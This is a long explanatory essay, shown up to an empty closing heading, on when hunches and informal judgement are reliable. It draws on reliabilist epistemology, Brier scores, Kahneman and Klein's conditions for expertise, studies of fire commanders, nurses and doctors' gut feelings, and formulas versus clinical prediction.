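# When Informal Judgement Is Reliable on Questions That Are Hard to Check

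## What informal judgement is and how its reliability can be measured

People hold views on many questions they cannot easily check, such as whether a colleague is honest, whether a mathematical conjecture is true, or when machines will be able to do most human work. Most of these views rest on an overall impression, and the people who hold them could not write out their reasoning for others to inspect. People have long disagreed about whether that is a fault, including in a 2025 exchange about "vibes" on the web forum LessWrong.

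"Informal judgement" is a neutral name for a belief of this kind, whether the holder calls it a hunch, a gut feeling or a vibe. Philosophers mean something slightly different by "intuition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) uses the word for cases in which a claim such as "a square cannot have five sides" simply seems true to someone who considers it. It excludes the hunches of experienced nurses, firefighters and chess players, who reach a verdict without consciously weighing the options. Hunches like theirs draw on tacit knowledge, which guides what people do although they cannot fully state it. They also concern things that either happen or don't, so one can ask how often they are right.

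### Trained judgement and absorbed belief

Two people can express the same hunch with the same confidence but have reached it in different ways. Suppose an orchard owner who has watched thirty springs predicts frost tonight, and her new neighbour predicts it too because she did. The owner's view is a trained judgement, which comes from her own practice with this kind of case. The neighbour's is an absorbed belief, which he took from someone nearby without checking it himself.

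Beliefs absorbed from other people can be very good. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of poisonous mushrooms, which people know to avoid without having to eat one, because somebody long ago did and fell ill. But they also note that doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries by convention, while it harmed their patients. To a young doctor who had absorbed it, the belief in bloodletting would have seemed about as sound as the rule about mushrooms seems to a child.

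The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an argument by the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. An informant forms a belief in a way that is not quite reliable enough to justify it, and a listener who hears and reasons without fault comes to believe it too. Goldberg holds that the listener's belief is still unjustified because of how the informant formed it. If he is right, an absorbed belief is about as reliable as its source, however careful the person who absorbed it, and ten neighbours who repeat the orchard owner's forecast don't make it more reliable.

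So we can't infer much about the reliability of one kind of informal judgement from evidence about the other. If a study finds that experienced nurses were right, that doesn't show that a view someone picked up from friends is reliable. An error that spread because people copied one another is also no reason to distrust the nurses.

Absorbed beliefs are also harder to check than they seem. The encyclopedia entry describes a driver, Roxanne, who has no independent reason to trust her fuel gauge. She reads "Full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many repetitions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. One diagnosis of her mistake is that her method could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. Someone who tests a social circle's opinions by asking its other members is doing something similar.

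### Reliability

In 1979, Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that a high proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. Frank Ramsey had written something similar about knowledge decades earlier. Goldman didn't set an exact threshold, but he thought the proportion should be well above one half and need not be 1. We can use this measure without deciding whether his theory of justification is right. The reliability of a way of judging is the proportion of the beliefs it produces on a given kind of question that are true.

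This measure does not depend on whether the judge can explain her judgements. Larrick and Feiler mention an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, from the stars to human behaviour, but whose predictions bear no relation to what people do. Goldman, by contrast, describes a woman named Geraldine who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. A friend who watches her can tell that she has a reliable method without being able to describe it. The reliability of hunches can be measured in the same way, provided that somebody can count how often they are right.

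The definition specifies "a given kind of question" because a process's success rate depends on how broadly the process is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near his house. His process could be called perception, vision, or the visual recognition of maples in good light, and each has its own rate of success. Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not settled it. For practical purposes, it is best to describe the process narrowly. The same entry lists "mere hunch" beside wishful thinking among the processes that frequently lead to false beliefs, but "hunch" covers both a nurse's sense that an infant on her ward is unwell and the same nurse's feeling about house prices. An average over the two would be a poor guide to either. Success rates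 also change over time. For example, a belief based on a weather forecast is more likely to be true now than it was twenty years ago.

A hunch can be reliable even when the person who has it has no reason to trust it. Laurence BonJour's imaginary clairvoyant, Norman, has a perfectly reliable faculty but no evidence that he has it or that such a faculty is even possible. He comes to believe that the President is in New York. He is right, but most readers still feel that his belief is unjustified. Reliabilists have several replies, none of them generally accepted. Whichever is best, a person in Norman's position who wanted to know whether to act on the belief would need either a record of the faculty's past successes or some account of how it works.

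### Calibration, telling cases apart, and the Brier score

When people answer yes or no, it is enough to count how often they are right. On uncertain questions, it is better for them to give probabilities, and there are then two separate abilities to measure.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Meteorologists do far better. In a 1977 study, it rained on 90% of the occasions when they gave a 90% chance of rain. However, a forecaster in a town where it rains on 40% of days could say "40%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier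 score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe as consistently giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950, combines both abilities in one number. For yes-or-no questions, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives it as

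Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of questions, f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds up the errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2, so scores from two sources are comparable only after a look at which formula each of them used.

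Suppose Ruth and Omar each forecast whether five bills will become law. Ruth knows only the base rate, about two bills in five, so she gives each bill a 0.4 probability of passing. Omar has a feel for the legislature and bases his forecasts on that.

| Bill | Became law? | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's squared error | Omar's forecast | Omar's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
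| B | yes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| C | no | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| D | no | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| E | no | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.24 | | 0.17 |

Omar wins, although he is the worse calibrated of the two: he said 0.9 three times and only two of those bills passed. The arithmetic behind this comes from a standard way of splitting the score, which Merkle and Hartman review:

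Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the base rate every time, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Ruth does that, so her miscalibration and discrimination are both zero and her score is 0.24. Omar's miscalibration adds 0.037 to the 0.24, but his discrimination subtracts 0.107, so his score is 0.17. The formula also implies that if two forecasters have equal scores on the same questions, neither can be better at both calibration and discrimination.

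Five questions are far too few to show whose judgement is better. If bill B had also failed, Omar would have scored 0.33, worse than if he had said 50% every time, and Ruth would have scored 0.20. That single result would have reversed their ranking. Showing that a person's hunches are good requires a long run of resolved questions, which many subjects don't have.

### The account of Kahneman and Klein

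A judgement can be scored only after the event, so someone deciding today whether to trust a hunch needs signs to look for beforehand. The best-known attempt to identify those signs is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had spent his among professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuition impressed him. They report that after several years of discussion they agreed on most of what mattered.

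Researchers in Klein's and Kahneman's traditions disagreed partly because they used different standards to judge expertise. Klein's tradition usually compares a professional with the best colleagues in the same field, while Kahneman's uses a statistical formula that makes the best use of the same information. An experienced clinician who outperforms every novice but not the formula can therefore count as an expert in Klein's tradition and still fall short in Kahneman's.

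Both men accept the definition of intuition given by Herbert Simon, who studied chess players: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." An expert notices a cue in the situation, and it brings to mind remembered information that supplies the answer. Simon and his colleague Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight. Larrick and Feiler recount an experiment in which Simon and Chase briefly showed masters and novices a chess position and asked them to reconstruct it. The masters did much better when the position came from a real game, but no better when the pieces were placed at random. A generally superior memory would have helped with both kinds of position, so the masters' advantage must come from recognising familiar patterns.

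If skilled intuition is recognition, it requires two things. The first is valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable connection to the outcome. A burning building very probably shows some early sign that it is about to collapse. By contrast, public information about a company is already reflected in its share price, so it gives a trader few signs of the next price movement. The connection between cue and outcome can be loose, as in poker, where luck plays a large part but some bets are still better than others. The judge also need not be able to name the cues, just as a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how.

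The judge must also have had a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The amount of practice needed varies enormously. The child needs few examples, while chess masters are usually said to need 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler note that some grandmasters have needed only about 3,000. They add that practice stops helping once it stops being difficult, so a guitarist who strums simple songs for years does not become a fine player.

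A 1992 review by James Shanteau fits this picture well. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that separated the two groups. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that Shanteau and others had anticipated their conclusions, so the review is not an independent test of their 2009 account. It supports using these conditions to judge whole professions more than it supports using them to decide which of one person's hunches to believe.

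Asking how sure a person feels does not show whether their judgement is reliable. Kahneman and Klein find no subjective sign by which people can tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the information is, and weak evidence is consistent when it is repetitive. Someone who has heard many acquaintances agree may therefore be more confident than the evidence warrants. Klein does point to weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who tend to refuse questions outside their competence. They may have learned the limits of their competence by working with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

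### Answering an easier question

People who lack the skill to make a judgement usually still come up with an answer. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate from university, who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade average, most people think of a figure almost at once, and it is about as impressive for a grade average as reading at four is for early reading. They have judged how precocious Julie was and reported the result as a forecast of her grades. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, which means answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch.

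Suppose Julie's early reading puts her two standard deviations above the average child, near the 98th percentile, and the correlation between early reading and university grades is 0.3 (an invented figure, but the real one is not high). The best guess then puts her grades 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, around the 73rd percentile. The intuitive answer stays close to the 98th. It is probably right that Julie is better than average but wrong about how much better, and the person judging could not detect the error from their feeling of knowing.

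People often accept the first answer that comes to mind, even when checking it would take seconds. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at leading American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. On a question that nobody can check for twenty years, even people who would check their answer have no way to do so.

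### Misleading feedback and uneven skill

Experience can also make a judge worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings "kind" when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story that gave him the idea, about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms showed. He believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt patients' tongues, and his predictions were invariably correct. But he did not wash his hands between patients, and he was spreading typhoid himself. He would have scored very well by a count of hits or by the Brier score, but he was wrong about why his predictions came true, and more cases would only have made him more confident.

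The pattern on that ward is common in less grim settings. Hogarth and his colleagues ask whether the setting in which someone learned matches the one in which they now have to judge. A manager who hires on the strength of a test sees how the successful candidates perform, but never sees how the rejected ones would have done. If the new recruits also get excellent mentors, they will do well partly for that reason, and the test will look better than it is. Larrick and Feiler describe a subtler case, in which a shop manager who orders too much stock can count exactly how much was left over, but one who sells out learns only that demand was higher than the order. People who learn from such records come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in the subject and rewarded for accuracy.

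The same professional can do some tasks in a kind setting and others in a wicked one. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein suspect that such "fractionated expertise" is the rule. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rainfall better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging what a company is worth but unable to say whether its shares will rise, because other analysts have made the same valuation and the price reflects it. The two opinions sound alike to a client, and probably to the analyst. Kahneman attributes much professional overconfidence to people getting ample feedback on their short-range tasks and carrying the resulting confidence over to long-range ones, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

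### Why hard-to-check questions strain the account

Late feedback is a problem partly because it gives people fewer answers to learn from. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain every day gets about 3,650 answers in ten years, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead waits that long for the first answer, and by then the methods behind the forecast have probably changed. Other questions come up too rarely for anyone to learn their patterns, and some never get an answer, such as whether a war would have broken out without a particular treaty. A person could not have learned to judge long-range, rare or unanswerable questions by practising on the questions themselves.

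The same problem applies to the other condition, that valid cues exist. To check this, someone has to compare judgements with outcomes, and Kahneman and Klein concede that the answer is not always obvious in advance. They treat long-range political forecasting as close to hopeless, but they could say so only because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent some fifteen years collecting and scoring such forecasts. Where no one has done that work, or no one can, an outsider cannot show whether valid cues exist. The lack of a record is a reason to distrust a confident hunch, but it does not show that the hunch is false or support the opposite one.

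The remaining possibility is that skill carries over from neighbouring questions. Larrick and Feiler doubt that it does when the tasks are very different. In their example, being able to escape checkmate has nothing to do with being able to detect fraud. It is less clear whether skill at forecasting one year ahead carries over to forecasting ten years ahead on the same subject. In Hogarth and colleagues' terms, that depends on how closely the setting in which the person learned resembles the one in which they are now guessing. The one-year record is evidence about the ten-year forecast only so far as the same cues work at both ranges, and we cannot tell from that record whether they do.

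## Nurses, doctors and fire commanders who sense danger early

Chess players find out within hours whether a judgement was sound, and they do so thousands of times over a career. If experience can ever teach people more than they can put into words, it should do so in chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how players of different strength chose their moves. He found that the best players looked at good moves sooner than weaker experts did, but did not look at many more moves overall. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, repeats de Groot's finding that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

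Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to find out what a master sees in those five seconds. They ran the memory experiment with real and random positions, testing only one master, one good club player and one beginner. Shown a middle-game position with about 25 pieces, the master put about 16 back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. Since people can hold only about five items in short-term memory, Chase and Simon reasoned that the master was storing groups of four or five pieces as single items, which they called chunks.

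The usual estimate that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 chunks comes from a computer simulation and some extrapolation, as Gobet explains in *Chunks*. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought it far too high, because the number halves if a player stores one pattern for both colours, and falls further if the same pattern serves anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested this with mirror images of real positions, which keep every attack and defence but move the pieces to other squares. Players remembered the mirrored positions less well, so the patterns seem to be tied to particular squares, and an estimate of about 50,000 still held. That is roughly the number of words a college-educated adult knows, and no master could write all those patterns out.

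Fast chess gives some idea of how far recognition alone can take a player. Chabris and Hearst counted grandmasters' blunders, meaning moves that a strong computer program rated at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. Grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes a move, and 6.85 when they had less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that calculating ahead matters a great deal. Gobet replied that if skill depended mainly on calculation, cutting the time to a sixth should have increased blunders far more. I find his reading more natural, although he concedes that the program catches only gross errors, so the hurried games may have been worse than the blunder rate shows.

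### One option at a time

Fire commanders often have less than thirty seconds to decide what to do, and no computer rates their choices. When Gary Klein began to study them in the 1980s, his first interviewee opened with "I don't make decisions" and said he just followed protocol, according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025). This turned out to be close to the study's main finding.

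For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. The officers estimated that they made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute. At 127 of the 156 points, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. Officers weighed options against each other at only 18, and eight of those came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week and was beyond the experience of the local crews.

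Klein and his colleagues turned this into the recognition-primed decision model. It runs as follows:

1. The commander takes in the scene: the colour of the smoke, the type of building, who may be inside.
2. The scene matches a type he knows. With the match come expectations about what will happen next and a queue of possible actions, the most typical first.
3. If the match is good, he orders the first action at once. If something about the case is odd, he first imagines carrying the action out.
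4. If it works in his imagination, he goes ahead. If it almost works, he changes it. If it fails, he drops it and takes the next in the queue.
5. If events then break his expectations, he reconsiders what kind of situation he is in.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a highway sign, and two firefighters were holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and realized this would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device had the same problem, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. These fasten from behind with one buckle. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

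The belt was a poor choice. It was made for sturdy people in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. The model explains how an experienced person quickly finds a workable option, but a better one may have been available.

The fifth step explains the most famous of these cases. An officer led his men into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement. He put his decision down to a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the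 quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern of fires he knew.

The officers explained some of what they had left unsaid when the interviewers pressed them. One had sent a hose in through the front of a house and thought this needed no explanation. When asked why he hadn't attacked from the back, which might have been faster, he said that would have driven the fire further into the house. But the officers never put some of their knowledge into words. One commander ordered his men off a factory roof because it felt spongy. Any roof can feel spongy to a novice, and the researchers concluded that people learn to tell a spongy roof from a solid one only by walking on both.

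### What the nurses had noticed

In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study using the same interview method in a neonatal intensive care unit. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, the nurses could identify babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did this, but when the researchers took them back through particular cases, they described a range of cues and patterns. Some of these cues were missing from the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so the nurses can't simply have been applying general medical training. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and used them to build a course for new nurses.

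A follow-up by Klein's company, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), shows in more detail what such interviews bring up. It looked at necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that killed 20% to 40% of the babies who developed it. The early signs are hard to read because almost every baby in intensive care shows some of them at some point. A slightly swollen belly, for example, may mean only that the gut is immature. Textbooks of the time usually listed the signs without separating early from late ones.

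Militello interviewed 19 nurses for up to two hours each. She had each nurse recall a baby, drew up a timeline, and asked what the nurse had seen at each point and how worried she had been. The nurses turned out to follow a fairly definite procedure. One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing girth or undigested milk in the stomach, make an experienced nurse slightly suspicious, and she starts looking for more. If she also finds signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she will usually call a doctor. A hard or discoloured belly is an emergency. Any one sign can have a harmless cause, and the nurses judged the signs together, against what was normal for that baby.

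So a good part of the hunch could be written down and taught, but not quite all of it. For example, one entry on Militello's list of infection signs is "look of the baby".

### Admired experts and remembered successes

Even if all these stories are true, they may not show reliable judgement. Managers nominated Militello's 14 senior nurses as experts, and some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could meet. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's tradition most often identify experts by their colleagues' opinions. Colleagues who have watched someone work for years know something about how good that person is, but they may also be impressed by confidence. Klein and colleagues say they studied how officers decided, not whether the decisions were correct, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents.

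Memory is another difficulty, because someone who knows that the floor collapsed may remember the quiet more vividly than she otherwise would. The fire researchers knew that officers might say what the researchers wanted to hear, so they first asked for rules and comparisons between options, and looked for other explanations only when officers could offer none. This makes the finding that officers rarely compare options more trustworthy, but it does less to ensure that officers remembered the cues accurately.

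After asking each nurse about a correct hunch, Militello went further than most and asked for one that had been wrong, then for a case the nurse had missed. But one example of each can't show how often each happens. She was also surprised to find few differences between the senior nurses and five newer ones. She suggests that two years on the ward may be enough to learn the skill. Because nobody's accuracy was scored, it is equally possible that interviews are bad at telling better judges from worse ones. According to the 1993 study's grant proposal, listed in the research funding database Grantome, other nurses would evaluate the results to check their validity. Their agreement would be some evidence, but the babies' later diagnoses would be much better evidence.

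To answer the sceptic, someone has to record for every case, before the outcome is known, whether there was a hunch, and then count how often danger followed with and without one.

### A gut feeling with a score

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reports on 3,890 children with acute illnesses seen by family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctors recorded whether they thought the illness was serious, based on the history and examination, and whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. A panel that did not know these answers later established that 21 of the children had gone into hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia or meningitis.

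The interesting children are the 3,369 whose illness did not look serious on examination. The researchers counted "unsure" as having the feeling, which gives these results:

| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor had the feeling | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| Doctor did not have it | 4 | 3,319 | 3,323 |
| Total | 6 | 3,363 | 3,369 |

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds:

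odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when the illness is present than when it is absent. Doctors had the feeling for 2 of the 6 seriously ill children (33%) and for 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%), so the ratio is 0.333 / 0.0131, or about 25.5. That is very strong for a feeling the doctor may not be able to explain.

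Before the feeling is taken into account, the odds of a serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying by 25.5 gives about 1 to 22, so about one child in 23 had a serious infection. That is 4.3%, which matches the 2 out of 46 in the table. With the feeling, a serious infection was about 24 times as likely as before, but the feeling was still a false alarm 22 times out of 23.

Serious illness was so rare that even a low rate of false alarms among healthy or mildly ill children produced far more false alarms than there were seriously ill children. If one child in ten had been seriously ill and the feeling had been just as informative, it would have raised the odds of serious illness from 1:9 to nearly 3:1, and doctors who had the feeling would have been right about three times in four. Knowing how often a person's hunches prove right therefore tells us little about how informative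 they are until we know the base rate.

Whether 22 false alarms for each sick child is too many depends on what the doctor does next. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, a more experienced colleague's opinion and clear advice to the parents about what to watch for, rather than sending every child who gives a doctor this feeling to hospital. These steps are a small burden compared with a missed case of meningitis. The absence of a bad feeling was much less informative. It lowered the chance of serious infection only from 0.18% to 0.12%, because doctors had no bad feeling about four of the six children.

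These results rest on very few cases. If doctors had felt uneasy about only one of those two children, the likelihood ratio would have halved. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, which corresponds to a chance of serious infection after a bad feeling of between about 1 in 70 and 1 in 8. Doctors also referred children more often when they had the feeling, and hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The paper's response to this concern is that the feeling was about as informative among children who had not looked seriously ill, whom doctors were not referring at first.

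The interview studies could have missed mistakes like these. A researcher who asked these doctors about times they had correctly sensed that a child was seriously ill would have heard about two children. Both stories might have been as impressive as the one about the collapsing floor. The doctors would probably not have mentioned the 44 false alarms or the four seriously ill children they missed.

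Apart from a few rare symptoms, the strongest influence on whether a doctor felt uneasy was what the parents said. When they said that this illness was different from anything their child had had before, the odds that the doctor felt uneasy were about 27 to 36 times as high, depending on which other signs the analysis included. The doctor's hunch thus seems to have drawn on judgement the parents had developed during their child's earlier illnesses. Drowsiness, changes in breathing and a child not laughing also mattered. Together, the recorded factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in whether doctors felt uneasy.

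### Does the feeling add anything to the signs?

A larger English study found less support for gut feeling. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases. Of those children, 1.8% went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But the difference nearly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the child's age and recorded signs such as wheezing and laboured breathing. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.11 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.89), where 1 means no association.

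On its own, the feeling did pick out children at higher risk. It added nothing detectable to the signs the clinician had already written on the form, as one would expect if intuition is recognition and the form lists most of the cues. Worryingly, clinicians gave the feeling extra weight anyway. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they felt uneasy about and 26% of the others, and a large gap remained after adjustment for the signs and for how ill they thought the child was.

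The two studies also measured different things. The Belgian doctors reported a feeling at odds with their own examination in a small minority of children, while many of the English clinicians seem to have ticked the box for any child who was plainly unwell. Turnbull and colleagues tried a narrower definition, a bad feeling about a child with a low severity score, and found no link with hospital admission. But only 242 children fitted it, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fourfold increase in the odds. The English study's outcome was also broader, because it included admissions for croup and wheezing, while the Belgian panel counted only serious infections. The English result suggests that the likelihood ratio of 25 is at the optimistic end of the evidence, but I would not treat it as a refutation.

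*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections*, a hospital study from 2019, found that clinicians had a bad feeling more often about feverish children who proved to have a serious bacterial infection than about those who did not. But the feeling was of limited use for prediction, especially when it came from trainees. Clinicians' sense of reassurance, the impression that an illness would pass by itself, did predict that the child had no such infection.

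The evidence on whether experience improves these feelings is mixed. In the hospital study, senior doctors' feelings were a better guide than trainees'. In Belgium, doctors were slightly less likely to report a feeling separate from the examination with each extra year in practice, and experienced doctors' feelings were no more accurate. In England, more experienced clinicians reported such feelings more often. If practice does train this kind of judgement, the Belgian result may reflect how rarely family doctors see hidden serious infections. At the Belgian rates, a doctor who sees ten mildly ill-looking children a week will meet one with such an infection about once a year. Vaccination has made these infections rarer still, and Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that doctors now have less experience with them than they used to. A nurse in intensive care watches very sick babies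 for whole shifts and sees the test results soon afterwards. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, her hunches should be better than a family doctor's, but the published accuracy figures here are for family doctors.

Doctors can combine gut feeling with a checklist. In an editorial in the *British Journal of General Practice*, Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that raises an alarm if any one of four warning signs is present: a bad gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, or diarrhoea in a child aged 12 to 30 months. The rule catches 97% of serious infections and correctly clears 87% of other children. At those rates, it would find about 20 of the 21 serious infections among all 3,890 Belgian children, with some 500 false alarms. Gut feeling alone found 13, with 107 false alarms.

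## Clinicians, interviewers and first impressions of people

The warning rule for sick children uses the doctor's gut feeling as one of four signs, which a fixed procedure turns into a verdict. Most professionals who judge people reach the verdict themselves. A psychologist reads the test results and the life history, perhaps discusses the case with colleagues, and comes to a view. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the clinical method. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure combines the data.

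In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas for the same people. The outcomes ranged from success in education to reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl attributed the clinicians' lower accuracy partly to their habit of ignoring base rates when they discussed an individual.

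Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), made the same comparison across 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in eight, and the two were about equal in 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Clinicians did at least as well as the formula in about half the studies, which is a better record than is usually reported. But a formula costs almost nothing to run, which is a reason to use it even when it is only as accurate as a clinician.

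The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies in which experts and formulas used the same tests, interviews and exercises. The formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with later ratings, against 0.28 for the experts' judgements. (A correlation of 0 means the predictions are no use, and 1 means they track the outcome perfectly.) These experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and often had more information about the applicants than the formulas used. For university grades, the correlations were 0.58 for the formulas and 0.48 for the experts. The experts did not outperform the formulas on any of the five outcomes studied, though on two of them the formulas' advantage disappeared under the strictest statistical correction.

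Years of practice seem to help little. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practising clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. They point out that a clinician may never find out for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed.

### Why formulas predict better

People have trouble when every cue is weak, as when they predict a stranger's career from a file. Statistical analysis can find the cues that help a little, and a formula then gives them the same weight every time. People are less consistent, and professionals who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein say that this literature contains no clear case of a formula succeeding by using a strong cue that the experts had missed. They would not expect one, because people are good at finding strong, simple cues when they get enough practice and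 quick feedback.

Psychologists separate these sources of error with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. The judge "sees" the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test scores. One can fit a linear formula, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, to the actual outcomes. One can also fit such a formula to the judge's own predictions. The lens model equation connects the two:

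r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula's predictions.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between her predictions and those of the linear formula fitted to them.
- G is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
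- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues does not capture.

Suppose a manager predicts how well applicants will do from their test scores, references and work history. She weights these cues nearly correctly (G = 0.9), the cues predict performance moderately well (Re = 0.6), and she applies her weights fairly consistently (Rs = 0.7). She has no further insight (C = 0). Her accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38.

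If a formula fitted to her own past predictions replaces her, it uses her weights, including the mistaken ones, but applies them the same way to every applicant. Rs therefore becomes 1, and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The formula uses no data on how past applicants turned out, so the gain comes entirely from consistency.

The manager's departures from the formula may reflect insights about particular people, which the second half of the equation accounts for. With these figures, such insights would make up for her inconsistency only if C were above 0.28. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found an average C of 0.05. Average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of the judges.

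### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

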